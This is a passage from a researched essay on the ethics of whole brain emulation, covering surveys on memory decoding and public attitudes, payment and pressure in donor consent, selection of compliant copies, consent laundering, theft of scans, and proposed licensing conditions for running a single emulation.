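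About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. They agreed much less about whether memories could be decoded from a preserved brain. Asked to imagine an animal's brain successfully preserved by Nectome's method, they gave a median probability of 41% that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, with answers clustering around 10% and 75%.

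Respondents next estimated the probability that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-based behaviour. The median was 40% if researchers had only the preserved brain and general data about the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from that individual's brain cells. Recordings made during life could therefore help a donor considerably, and the healthy researcher has the most time to arrange them. But the question assumed far more thorough recordings than anyone can make in a human today.

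Even 40% is probably too high for the dying patient, and more so for the cryonics patient, because the question assumed ideal preservation.

The median neuroscientist gave a human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, a 50% chance by about 2125 and a 90% chance by 2200. The 2125 date is much later than Schons's guess of the late 2040s, even allowing for his 50-year margin of error. A donor who signs a form in 2026 might be giving instructions to people who have not yet been born.

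Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which should have kept it from attracting mainly brain preservation enthusiasts. Kendziorra and McKenzie both work in brain preservation and would presumably welcome high numbers, but the published results include the specialists' lower median for decoding memories, 30% against 50% in the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

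The neuroscientists also guessed what their colleagues would say about decoding memories, and their guesses correlated strongly with their own opinions (0.76). A donor who consulted only one optimistic neuroscientist might therefore hear that the chances were good and that most of the field agreed. Disclosure would inform her better if it included the whole range of answers.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation by its internal causal structure and its behaviour, and asked participants to set moral and philosophical questions aside. An emulation could meet this definition whether or not it felt anything, and whether or not it was the same person as the donor, so the participants' answers don't address suffering.

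### Approval of a scientist who uploads himself

Psychologists have studied public opinion mainly with vignettes, short stories that participants read and judge. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his nerve cells one at a time and copy his brain's functions onto a computer. When they finish, they shut down, his body collapses, and he then wakes up inside the computer.

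Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7, including one that the scientist's decision was appalling. The researchers reversed the ratings of the negative statements and averaged all nine into an approval score with a midpoint of 4. The average score was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. Overall, participants approved only slightly.

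People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, but the correlation was weak (−0.19), accounting for less than 4% of the variation in approval. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

The group's earlier work suggests other influences on attitudes to uploading. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes the group's summary of four studies with 952 participants. Older people, people who valued purity and people easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. Science fiction fans and people anxious about death accepted it more. Laakasuo (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, reports that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, also predicts approval.

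The result about death anxiety is only weak evidence that fear may lead a dying patient to mistake an experiment for a treatment, because approving of a character's choice is different from volunteering, and a frightened person can still understand what she is signing.

The 2023 story is of little use for judging a consent exception. In it, the experiment succeeds and nothing suggests that the upload suffers. Participants also read that the scientist himself wakes up, which answers for them the identity question that philosophers dispute. And the scientist undergoes gradual replacement rather than a scan, and Weber thinks a person could survive gradual replacement.

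Laakasuo and colleagues had the scientist's body die in their scenario so that participants would not think about two copies of one mind. That was sensible for their purposes, but it left out the case in which consent is most doubtful. Someone could approve of the scientist and still object if he stayed alive, ordered a second copy and ignored its complaints.

Disapproval is also ambiguous, because a participant who thought the scientist had killed himself might have been condemning suicide rather than uploading. The researchers acknowledge this, but say that an earlier study with the same story accounted for attitudes to suicide and still found the other effects. In the earlier work, people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which suggests that many of them did not see it as suicide.

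### Support for a ban

The Sentience Institute has surveyed American adults about sentient AI since 2021. In its most recent published wave, from November and December 2024, 66% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people supported a ban on developing sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Support was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Sampling error for a sample of this size is about three percentage points either way, so the latest rise could be partly chance.

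In 2024 the researchers also surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for academic studies, and only 57% supported the ban. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample, but adjusting for such differences did not reliably explain the gap.

This is a reason to be careful with the vignette study, which also recruited through Prolific. Nearly two-thirds of its participants were atheists or agnostics. Believers in an afterlife approved less, so a more typical sample would probably have disapproved more. Consistent with this, the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 59% of American adults opposed uploading human minds to computers. It also reports 70% support for a global ban on developing sentience in AI, higher than the 62% above, perhaps because the question or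 the sample differed.

People who support a ban on sentient AI may not have had emulations in mind. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers the 2021 and 2023 surveys, which gave respondents a definition of AIs that included "virtual copies of human brains". Even so, most respondents probably pictured a robot or a chatbot, and few can have thought about a dying person who had asked to be copied.

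The 2023 figures are compatible with considerable support for an exception. If the same people answered both questions and the percentages have the same base, between 11% and 41% supported the ban without opposing uploading. The low figure assumes that everyone who opposed uploading also wanted the ban, and the high figure assumes that everyone who did not oppose uploading wanted the ban. The institute publishes its survey data, so somebody could probably narrow this range without a new survey. But even people who held both views might have done so for reasons other than the donor's consent.

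### The question to ask

None of these surveys included a question about whether a donor's consent should exempt her emulation from a ban. It is unclear whether anyone has asked this elsewhere. The interviews with organoid donors come closest, but an organoid, unlike an emulation, has no memory of giving consent.

A suitable question would mention the ban, avoid saying who wakes up, and admit that things may go wrong. For example:

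*The law forbids making computer systems that might be able to suffer. Maria is dying. She asks a company to scan her brain after her death and run a detailed computer model of it. The model might suffer. Experts disagree about whether it would be Maria or a new person with her memories. Should the law allow the company to run it?*

Some people would let the company go ahead even without Maria's request, so this version alone would not show that consent made any difference. A random half of the participants should instead read that Maria left her brain to science and never mentioned emulation. The difference in support between the two groups would measure the effect of her request.

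Researchers could vary two other details in the same way. In some versions, a harmless scan would leave Maria alive alongside the model, as the healthy researcher hopes to be. In some, the model would wake in distress and ask to be switched off, and participants would say whether Maria's agreement allowed the company to keep it running. Varying all three details gives eight versions. With 1,600 participants, each comparison would be between two groups of 800, which is enough to estimate a difference to within about five percentage points.

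The survey would also need comprehension checks like those in the organoid research, and it should ask directly whether Maria's agreement counts as the model's own. Researchers could then ask respondents who say yes whether the model could agree to an operation on a living Maria.

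## Evidence on payment, pressure and misuse of consent

In that survey question, nobody pays Maria or urges her to ask for an emulation. A real exception would also attract donors who needed money, donors whose families or employers wanted the scan, and companies seeking signed consent that they could use for other purposes. Nobody has yet had a working emulation to sell, so the evidence about abuse comes from related practices and from economic models. That evidence is much stronger for some kinds of abuse than for others.

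### Payment

Research ethicists call an offer an undue inducement if it is so attractive that it leads someone to disregard or misjudge a risk they would otherwise refuse. Good pay alone does not make an offer undue, since a volunteer who understands the risk may reasonably decide to accept it for $500. Ethicists also worry about unjust inducement, in which the people who volunteer for the money are mainly poor.

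Much of the early evidence came from questions about hypothetical trials. *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research* describes a survey by Bentley and Thacker in which higher pay, up to $1,800, made 270 university students more willing to join even the riskier trials. But people who sensibly weigh money against risk would answer the same way.

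Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested real offers in two trials that were already recruiting, one on ways to stop smoking and one on getting hospital patients to walk more. They randomly varied what patients would receive for joining.

| Trial | Joined for nothing | Joined for the smaller sum | Joined for the larger sum |
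|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | 22% | 36% ($200) | 47% ($500) |
| Walking (642 people) | 45% | 48% ($100) | 43% ($300) |

If payment makes people less sensitive to risk, the perceived risk of a trial should deter paid candidates less than unpaid ones. Halpern and colleagues decided in advance to rule out undue inducement only if the upper confidence limit for this difference was below an odds ratio of 2.0. The limits were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial, both well below 2.0. A similar test found no unjust inducement. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how risky candidates thought the trial was, how long they spent reading about the risks, or how well they understood the trial.

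Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, object that the margin of 2.0 is an ethical choice that no data can justify. Suppose 40% of paid candidates enrol however risky they think the trial is. Under this margin, the payment is an undue inducement if high perceived risk cuts unpaid enrolment from 40% to 25%, but not if it cuts it to 26%. They are right about the margin, but their objection has limited force here because, in the same example, an odds ratio of 1.15 is a drop from 40% to only about 37%.

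The fear that modest payments make people overlook modest risks therefore looks mostly mistaken. In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that payment in the same two trials was associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. But Halpern told The Hospitalist that his results concerned "moderate incentives in low-risk trials", and his co-author Hitsman said in Medical Xpress (2021) that people considering riskier treatments might respond differently.

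Selling a scan would involve a large sum and significant risk. If 1,000 copies each earned their owner $10 a day in profit, the scan would bring in $3.65 million a year, so a company could afford to offer the donor a million dollars. Ngo and colleagues think exorbitant payments, or payments aimed at the vulnerabilities of the poorest people, could still be undue.

A larger difference is that Halpern's patients bore the risk themselves, whereas if the emulation is a new person, the donor is paid and the emulation bears the risk. The donor might fully understand the danger and accept it for money, which would not be undue inducement but something worse. The closest precedent in research is paying parents to enrol a child. European Union rules on drug trials forbid giving parents anything beyond expenses and lost earnings.

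#### The comparison with kidneys

Nearly every country forbids people to sell a kidney, though they may donate one. Iran is the exception usually cited. Legislators evidently did not think a competent adult's consent was enough when someone was paying for the kidney.

The best-known evidence for bans on organ sales is a 2002 study by Madhav Goyal and colleagues, who interviewed 305 people in Chennai, India, who had sold a kidney. Almost all had sold to pay off debts, for an average of $1,070. About three-quarters were still in debt, and 79% would not recommend selling a kidney to others. Defenders of a legal market reply that a ban takes away a poor person's best option without giving her a better one. India had also outlawed the trade in 1994, so some of these sellers had dealt with criminals and might have been treated better in a regulated market. The interviews show that people regret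 such sales, but they don't separate regret caused by the sale itself from regret caused by its being illegal.

A donor who sells a scan for use after her death gives up much less than a kidney seller does, which is a reason to allow the sale. But if the law forbids her to take money for a risk to her own body, there is more reason to forbid payment for a risk to somebody else.

### Pressure

Having no alternative but death does not invalidate a dying patient's consent to emulation, since surgeons operate every day on people in the same position. Coercion normally requires a threat, and a company that offers to scan her brain did not cause her disease.

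An offer of emulation could take advantage of a desperate patient. Suppose she cannot afford the $250,000 that Nectome quotes for preservation, and a company offers to preserve her for free if it can sell ten years of her emulation's work. Courts have dealt with similar bargains in rescues at sea. In a 1903 English case, a tug master had told the crew of a ship in danger that his price was "£1,000 or no rope". The court set the agreement aside and awarded him £200, but it did not hold that the crew had been wrong to accept help. The patient's agreement to be emulated could similarly be valid even if the terms were extortionate. The analogy fails if the emulation is a new person, because the ship's owners would have paid for their own rescue, whereas the patient would be giving away somebody else's labour.

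An employer might want a skilled worker's scan so that copies could do her job. Threatening to dismiss her if she refused would plainly be coercion, but she might feel the same pressure without a threat. If a colleague agreed to be scanned and his copies did the work for a fraction of her salary, she would soon have to choose between selling her own scan and losing her income.

Prisoners are less free to refuse. Inmates of Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia took part in skin experiments for more than twenty years, partly because the experiments paid much better than other prison work. American federal rules now forbid researchers to offer advantages so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that prisoners could not weigh the risks properly. The rules also bar parole boards from taking participation into account. In 2023, two Massachusetts legislators nevertheless proposed taking between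 60 days and a year off the sentences of prisoners who donated bone marrow or an organ. The proposal was heavily criticized and did not become law. A scan would be even easier to ask for, because a prisoner could gain early release by promising to be scanned after death.

Families can pressure people to consent or to refuse. Because of this, transplant teams interview living kidney donors alone, and many will tell the family only that a reluctant donor is "not suitable", so that he does not have to admit he refused. A dying woman whose children beg her not to leave them may find it just as hard to refuse emulation. Her children might be acting out of love, and a court would probably accept her signed consent as valid.

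Evidence from medicine shows that all these pressures exist, but not how often they would undermine a donor's consent to emulation. A patient who wants to please her children may also want to be emulated, and there may be no fact about which motive led her to consent.

### Choosing people who will agree

A company that can find people who agree to everything does not have to bribe or threaten anyone. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) explains how companies in a market would find such people.

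He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not much mind whether there are more people like her. She will agree to a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. The copy could borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay it from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the least she would accept, she keeps agreeing to copies, and the extra lawyers push wages down towards that minimum. Emulations who would only accept higher wages stop copying sooner, so a large share of contract lawyers end up as copies of whoever would accept the least. The same happens in other trades, and billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

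Hanson does not regard this as a disaster, because the copies would value even a hard life. Caplan (2016), another economist, expects something closer to slavery, in which employers choose docile people, run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out what they can do, and then threaten the rest with pain if they do less. He is untroubled only because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. In another post, on Econlib (2016), he asks why a business that copies a tiny, hand-picked group would choose anyone but the most "robot-like" people.

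Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extends the argument to copies that accept deletion. People work best when they are rested and interested. An operator could save an emulation in that state, run a new copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. It works smoothly only if the copies do not object. Copies of some donors might not, because they regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, or because they would die for a cause as a soldier might. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, these emulations would outcompete the ones that insisted on staying alive.

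Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that such devotion is unnecessary. He argues that copies can agree before they exist to the terms of their lives, including when they will end, and that this requires only some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his later book, describes short-lived copies called "spurs", which might do one job for a couple of subjective hours and then end.

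A spur would remember agreeing to this an hour earlier, but it might feel differently when its time ran out. Shulman also suggests replacing copies regularly before their values drift. This is meant to protect the operator against disloyalty, but it also means no copy lives long enough to change its mind.

These are models rather than observations, and Hanson's depends on emulation arriving before human-level artificial intelligence, which looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 1994. If other software does the work more cheaply, copying people will be less profitable. The argument about selection, however, requires only an employer who can choose whom to copy and how many times.

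#### What assent after waking is worth

Suppose a company scans 10,000 volunteers. All but ten refuse to allow extra copies, so the company runs one emulation of each person who refused. The other ten agree to anything, and it runs a million copies of each. If an inspector then asked the running emulations whether they had agreed to mass copying, 99.9% would say yes, even though 99.9% of the donors had refused.

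Selection also makes any one emulation's assent weaker evidence that its life is good. The figures below are invented. They assume that the inspector starts by giving a 50% chance that an emulation's life is good and a 50% chance that it is bad, and then hears the emulation say that it wants to go on.

| Emulation | Chance it says yes if its life is good | Chance it says yes if its life is bad | Chance its life is good, given a yes |
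|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary donor | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| From a donor chosen for agreeableness | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Edited until it says yes | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An inspector can learn from an ordinary emulation's answer because the emulation would probably have complained if its life were bad. The inspector could have predicted an edited emulation's answer without asking, so that answer is no evidence of whether its life is good.

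An agreeable emulation may be telling the truth. Monasteries attract people who like silence, which is no reason to think the monks' contentment is false. But a monk can leave if he turns out to be wrong about himself, and the abbot cannot edit him to remove his wish to leave.

### Consent laundering

Choosing compliant donors at least involves asking them, but consent laundering can begin with a donor who is not compliant. Suppose the dying patient signs a carefully written form that allows one emulation, run at normal speed, so that she can go on living with her husband.

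1. An honest laboratory explains everything and obtains her signature. Her consent is valid.
2. The laboratory goes bankrupt, and a company buys the scan along with the form.
3. The company edits the emulation to make it less homesick, then to help it concentrate, then to make it keener to please. It records each change as maintenance, and the file keeps the donor's name.
4. The company moves the file to a country that requires only proof of the donor's consent, and rents out copies. The proof is genuine.

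Consent can be misused without forgery, because each new holder can rely on the previous holder's assurance about consent, as the Army did with Doris Stauffer's body.

The second step has already happened with genetic data. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held the data of about 15 million customers. More than two dozen American states went to court to stop it from selling the data without customers' consent. That July, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the company for $305 million and promised to keep its existing privacy policies. The outcome was fairly good, but customers had no way to guarantee it when they sent in their samples.

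Precedents for the third step are harder to find, because no one has edited a person in this way. But small edits could add up. If each one preserved 99% of whatever makes the emulation resemble the donor, 100 edits would preserve about 37%, yet no single edit would be an obvious point at which to ask for new consent. The company also could not defend itself by saying the result was still the donor, because she would then be entitled to refuse the work.

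#### Profit from copied cells

Courts and families have argued for decades about who may profit when somebody copies a patient's cells. In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking whether they could use it for research. She died that October. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to keep dividing in the laboratory. Scientists shared them and companies sold them, but her family learned about it only in the 1970s. HeLa cells also contaminated other cultures, so many researchers published results about cells they had mislabelled. A company might similarly lose track of whose mind it had edited, especially if it didn't want to know.

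In 1976, John Moore consented to have his spleen removed at the University of California, Los Angeles, to treat his leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, then developed a cell line from Moore's tissue, and the university patented it. For years, Golde had Moore fly in from Seattle to give more samples without telling him why they were valuable. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore could sue Golde for concealing his research and financial interests. But it did not let Moore claim that the cells were still his property, partly because this could make every laboratory that later received them liable, even innocent ones.

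Applied to brain scans, the ruling would protect the donor at the first step of the laundering sequence but not the second. The laboratory that took her signature would have to disclose its plans to make money, but a company that bought the scan later would owe her nothing under this reasoning.

In 2021, Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells products made with HeLa cells, for unjust enrichment. The two sides settled in August 2023 on confidential terms. The settlement shows that a company may find it worth paying to end such a claim, but no court decided whether a company that profits from copies seventy years later owes their source anything. Both disputes were also about money and respect. Because HeLa cells cannot suffer, a payment to the family could settle everything in dispute, but paying the donor's husband would not help an emulated copy that somebody was still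 renting out.

### Stolen scans

A thief could run an upload without the donor's consent. Hanson warns that pirates who obtained a single copy of an upload could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates to make them work. Shulman expects the temptation to pirate uploads to be greater than for any existing software, because most businesses spend much more on labour than on software.

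Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the safety of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They are concerned with stolen computing time and its effects on international stability, but anyone who can seize the machines that run emulations can probably take the emulations too. They tentatively favour publishing research and software openly if those machines can be kept secure. If they can't, openness may make things worse, because a thief would have the software to run stolen emulations.

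Past breaches suggest that security often fails. In 2023, hackers used recycled passwords to get into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, and through those accounts they obtained information about 6.9 million people. The size of a brain scan would give some protection at first. Even a finished model that stored only four bytes for each of 100 trillion connections would take up 400 terabytes. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about 37 days, though an employee could carry it out on disks sooner.

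Scans can be stolen wherever they are stored, even in a country that forbids running them, so the risk of theft is not mainly an argument about consent. An exception would add to the risk by giving more people a reason to be scanned. It would also create a legal trade in which a stolen scan with a plausible consent form might go unnoticed.

### Whether a ban drives the work underground

Defenders of the exception can reply that banning emulation would make these problems worse. Chomanski warns that a ban could help black markets run by unscrupulous people. Hanson would rather tax uploads than forbid them, because he thinks some country would develop them anyway and others would make and copy them in secret. Shulman adds that a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies might grow so fast that stricter countries would give up their rules to keep pace.

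The reply is weakest for the early years. If the first human emulation costs tens of billions of dollars, as Schons guesses, no criminal gang will build one. A government might, and the competition between countries that Shulman describes is more worrying than the black market. Secret use becomes much more plausible once the software exists and a scan is cheap to run.

Human cloning is an encouraging comparison because nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby in almost thirty years, although several people have claimed to be making one. This may be partly because cloning is difficult and few people want it. Gene editing is less encouraging because one determined researcher was enough to break the rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, which his country's rules prohibited. He went to prison, which may have discouraged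 others.

A legal alternative also reduces a black market only if it offers what the black market's customers want. A dying patient who could be emulated lawfully would have little reason to go to criminals, so the reply is fairly strong in her case. A company that wanted 10,000 obedient workers would still have to break the law, because one emulation per donor would not be enough.

Legal trade can help smugglers pass off illegal goods as legal. In 2008, an international agreement allowed four African countries to sell stockpiled ivory to China and Japan, in the hope of undercutting poachers. The economist Solomon Hsiang and the ecologist Nitin Sekar later estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about 66% when the sale was announced. Other researchers dispute their analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the same tactic would work well for brain scans because a scan,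 unlike a tusk, can be copied, and one genuine consent form could accompany any number of copies.

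## Conditions for licensing consent-based emulation

A regulator who checks only consent forms will achieve little if a laboratory can reuse one genuine form for any number of copies. It would be better to license a named laboratory to run one particular emulation, and then to inspect what the laboratory does. Governments already vet fertility clinics, medical experiments and adoptive parents, so there is some evidence about how well such vetting works.

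### Existing regimes

Britain's fertility regulator is probably the closest model for licensing emulation. It has licensed and inspected clinics since 1991, and each clinic must name a person who is responsible for what happens there. The parents' consent is not enough for treatment, because the clinic must also consider the welfare of any child who may be born.

Clinics licensed under Britain's fertility regime have kept poor records of consent, and an exception for consent-based emulation would rely heavily on such records. In 2015 a senior judge, Sir James Munby, reported that 51 of 109 licensed clinics had found anomalies in their records of consent to legal parenthood, including missing forms. These clinics were inspected and had no obvious motive to cheat. A court can correct such a mistake by declaring who the legal parents are, but it could not undo an emulation's suffering. The regulator's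 job also largely ends with the treatment, whereas most of what could go wrong with an emulation would happen after it started running.

A research ethics board can follow a study while it runs. The philosopher John Basl has suggested that research on artificial consciousness needs similar oversight, but Chomanski doubts that such boards would protect emulations. One critic he cites thinks they fail at their own aims, and according to other studies, there are no workable criteria for judging the boards. They may still work well, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that they fail. But a board mostly reads plans and reports, and the people who write the reports usually want the experiment to continue.

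LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argued that the state should license parents as it licenses drivers. Drivers need licences because bad driving hurts other people, safe driving takes competence, and examiners have a "moderately reliable" way to test for that competence. LaFollette adds that we already vet adoptive parents and should continue to. Making an emulation easily meets the first two criteria, but it fails the third because nobody can yet tell whether a laboratory is competent before it runs an emulation.

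The philosopher Christopher Freiman objects to parental licences because politics often shapes such policies more than evidence about parenting does. Chomanski expects special interests to capture emulation licensing in the same way if money or prestige depends on it. The danger may be greater with emulation, because parental licences would affect so many voters that abuses would be hard to hide, while an emulation regulator might deal with three or four rich companies and a public that had never met an emulation.

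Chomanski also cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. These studies are hard to interpret because officials tend to investigate families that are already in trouble.

#### Competing protectors

Chomanski would rather not depend on a single regulator, because emulations could not leave one that was lazy or corrupt. He imagines emulations that earn wages and pay private agencies to protect them. An agency that neglected its clients would lose them to rivals, who would therefore have a reason to look for neglected emulations. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes.

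This would suit a healthy emulation with a job, but it would not help a faulty one that, in its first hour, might be unable to speak, let alone compare agencies. Chomanski sees a similar problem with emulated animals, which could not sign contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect damaged human emulations, although he notes that it would give potential plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse.

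Switching protectors might also be harder than he assumes. Linssen and Koene warn of "operator lock-in", in which a model depends so closely on one company's hardware that it is difficult to move. An emulation can also enforce its contract with an agency only if a court will hear the case. A sensible compromise would let a public regulator decide whether an emulation may wake, and let the emulation choose its own protectors later.

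#### California's law on digital replicas

In 2024 California passed a law about contracts that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or appearance. Under California's *Labor Code section 927*, such a term is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

- The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The term does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific detail.
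- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that expressly covers replicas.

A term is unenforceable only if all three conditions are true, so either a specific description or negotiation by a lawyer can be enough to make it enforceable. The law firm Perkins Coie discusses a stricter reading that requires both a specific description and representation, but says the plain language appears to contradict it. A vague term can also be enforceable if the uses fit the original contract and the character of the recorded performance.

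An emulation that answered customers' emails all day, without the donor's face or voice, would fall outside the California law. A licence for emulation should therefore have its own rule, which should adopt the stricter reading and require both a specific description and an independent lawyer, to protect the donor from signing something she does not understand. The rule would also need to protect the emulation itself, whereas the California law does not need to protect a replica, because a recording cannot suffer.

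### A list of conditions

Each condition below answers a failure that could occur with an emulation or that has already occurred in a related practice.

| Condition | Failure it answers | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent, renewed during the donor's life | Companies stretch vague or outdated forms | Nothing, since a company could do this now |
| Careful choice of the first donor | Donors volunteer under pressure, or companies pick docile ones | Agreement on which traits to look for |
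| One emulation, no faster than a human brain | Mass copying, and distress that outpaces any rescue | A way to detect secret copies |
| No sale of the scan | Consent laundering after a bankruptcy or takeover | A statute that binds creditors and buyers |
| An independent guardian from the first moment | Nobody can object while the emulation is unable to speak | A court's power to appoint one |
| Staged activation | A fault affects a whole mind for a long time | Successful animal emulations |
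| Distress criteria that trigger a pause | Suffering goes unnoticed | Tested signs of distress in emulations |
| Early assent after waking | The donor's signature replaces the emulation's own view | A way to tell whether the answer is free |
| The emulation's control of its hardware | Whoever owns the machine can erase, edit or copy it | Secure hardware and a right to own it |
| Legal personhood | The emulation cannot sue or enforce a promise | Legislation, and repeal of contrary laws in some places |
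| Money for lifelong care | The operator abandons a damaged or unprofitable emulation | Any idea of the running costs |

The first condition needs an adjustment for donors who die. A rule requiring donors to renew consent every ten years, like the one for stored sperm and eggs, would exclude almost everyone dying now, because human emulation may be a century away and their consent would lapse before then. The donor could instead appoint an agent, and successors to the agent, who could withdraw her consent but never widen it.

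The ban on sales should also cover takeovers, since a buyer can get a scan by buying the company that holds it. The licence could end when control of the laboratory changes, and the scan could then go to a custodian the donor had named, or be destroyed if she had preferred that.

### Choosing the first donor

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) describe how they would choose the first person to upload. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude people with significant brain injuries, dementia, certain psychiatric disorders or convictions for violent crime. The finalists would live with each other and the research team for as long as the project could afford, partly so that anyone with doubts could drop out in time. The donor would then get lifelong support, because she would have lost nearly all her privacy. Feygin and colleagues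 would also consider seeking consent from her close relations, whose secrets the emulation would know.

The conditions would bar members of the research team and their relatives from volunteering. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule because laboratory staff might have felt pressured to donate their DNA. The healthy researcher would therefore have to volunteer for another team's project. The cryonics patient could not take part in the trial period, and the dying patient might not live long enough to finish it. The dying patient has the most to gain, but excluding both patients from the first attempt seems reasonable because operators would find it easiest to interpret an emulation of a healthy person they had come to know well.

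Another, more doubtful recommendation is to choose a donor who is fairly passive and averse to conflict. Feygin and colleagues recommend this because they fear an emulation that becomes far more intelligent than people and turns against them. But an emulation of such a person might tolerate a great deal before it complained. A kind but stubborn donor, such as someone who has resigned from jobs on principle and once walked out of a clinical trial, would better protect the emulation. If there is only one emulation and it runs no faster than a person, it probably poses so little danger to others that its own safety should determine the choice of donor.

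Cryonicists may have another use for early emulations. Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, argues that any method of reviving cryonics patients needs testing on human subjects first, and that ethical principles will favour using simulations and emulations for this. However, if a human emulation can suffer, using it in place of a human subject only shifts the risk to the emulation. These tests should need the same licence as any other use.

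### Waking the emulation

Rothblatt's plan for waking a mind in stages suits modular software better than a scanned brain, but operators could still increase testing gradually. After emulating animals, they could run the human model for a few seconds, then a minute, then an hour, with fresh approval each time. Each run should continue from where the previous one stopped, if the model still works, because restarting from the scan might create a new subject for every test.

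Staff could also run the emulation slowly at first. At 1/120 of natural speed, if they took ten minutes to notice distress and stop it, the emulation would suffer for five seconds of its own time. They could raise it to normal speed once it needed to talk to people.

The licence should specify in advance which signs will trigger a pause. According to BioEdge, Sandberg's rule is that we should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Since the emulation would feel nothing during a pause, even weak signs of distress should trigger one. The guardian, rather than the laboratory, should then decide whether to resume.

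Choosing those signs will be difficult. Linssen and Koene propose checking an emulation's fidelity at two levels. Tests of the network would compare, for example, how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Tests of the person would include mazes, card sorting, memory for drawings and recall of events from the donor's life. The emulation should match the donor rather than score well, so a dyslexic donor's emulation should be dyslexic too. They say that there is no agreed set of tests, that it is unclear which scores would be good enough, and that even a comprehensive set would not be enough to establish fidelity.

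The personal tests also require an awake, cooperative emulation, so they come too late to prevent suffering at the start. An emulation could probably also sort cards correctly while miserable. The tests would still help show whether its answers about its feelings came from a mind much like the donor's.

In the IEET essay, Rothblatt expects regulators to dismiss the first conscious software as "just code". The first mindclones would then arise with little or no formal protection, and only commercial versions would need approval. A law could avoid this by requiring a licence to run any model of a whole human brain, even if nobody has proved that the model is conscious.

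### Protecting it afterwards

A court should appoint the guardian before the first run, and neither the laboratory nor the donor should be able to dismiss her. The donor may suggest someone, but a surviving donor should not take the job herself if her career depends on the experiment. A fund set up beforehand should pay the guardian, so that she does not need the operator's goodwill.

The guardian should ask the emulation, in private, whether it wants to continue. She could ask after the first hour, day, month and year, and before anyone edits it. She should tell it what people have learned since the donor signed, including how other emulations have fared. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation must honour a contract it had no part in signing, and whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working on the project. A licence should not require the emulation to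 honour the contract, and it should forbid terminating the emulation for stopping work.

Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, would give emulated people strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since that hardware is in a sense their body. Encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help enforce this. Chomanski replies that the people who enforce these protections would be no more trustworthy than the people they guard against. But that objection applies to every legal right, and good encryption would at least reduce the number of people an emulation had to trust.

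An emulation's control of its own hardware could conflict with the duty to pause it. A machine that nobody else can interfere with would protect a healthy emulation, but it could trap a distressed one that was unable to ask for help. The answer may be to separate the power to pause from the power to copy or edit. The guardian or the operator could pause the emulation at any time, but copying or editing it would require a key, which the guardian would hold until the emulation was competent and then hand over. At that stage, the emulation should also be able to prevent further pauses, because the operator could otherwise use them to silence it.

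An emulation without legal personhood could not own its hardware or the key. A donor in Idaho or Utah might look to pet trusts as a substitute, since American states let people set up trusts for an animal's care and have someone enforce them. A legislature could extend such trusts to emulations without deciding whether they are people. This would be a useful stopgap, but a competent emulation should be able to change trustees, which pet trusts do not let an animal do.

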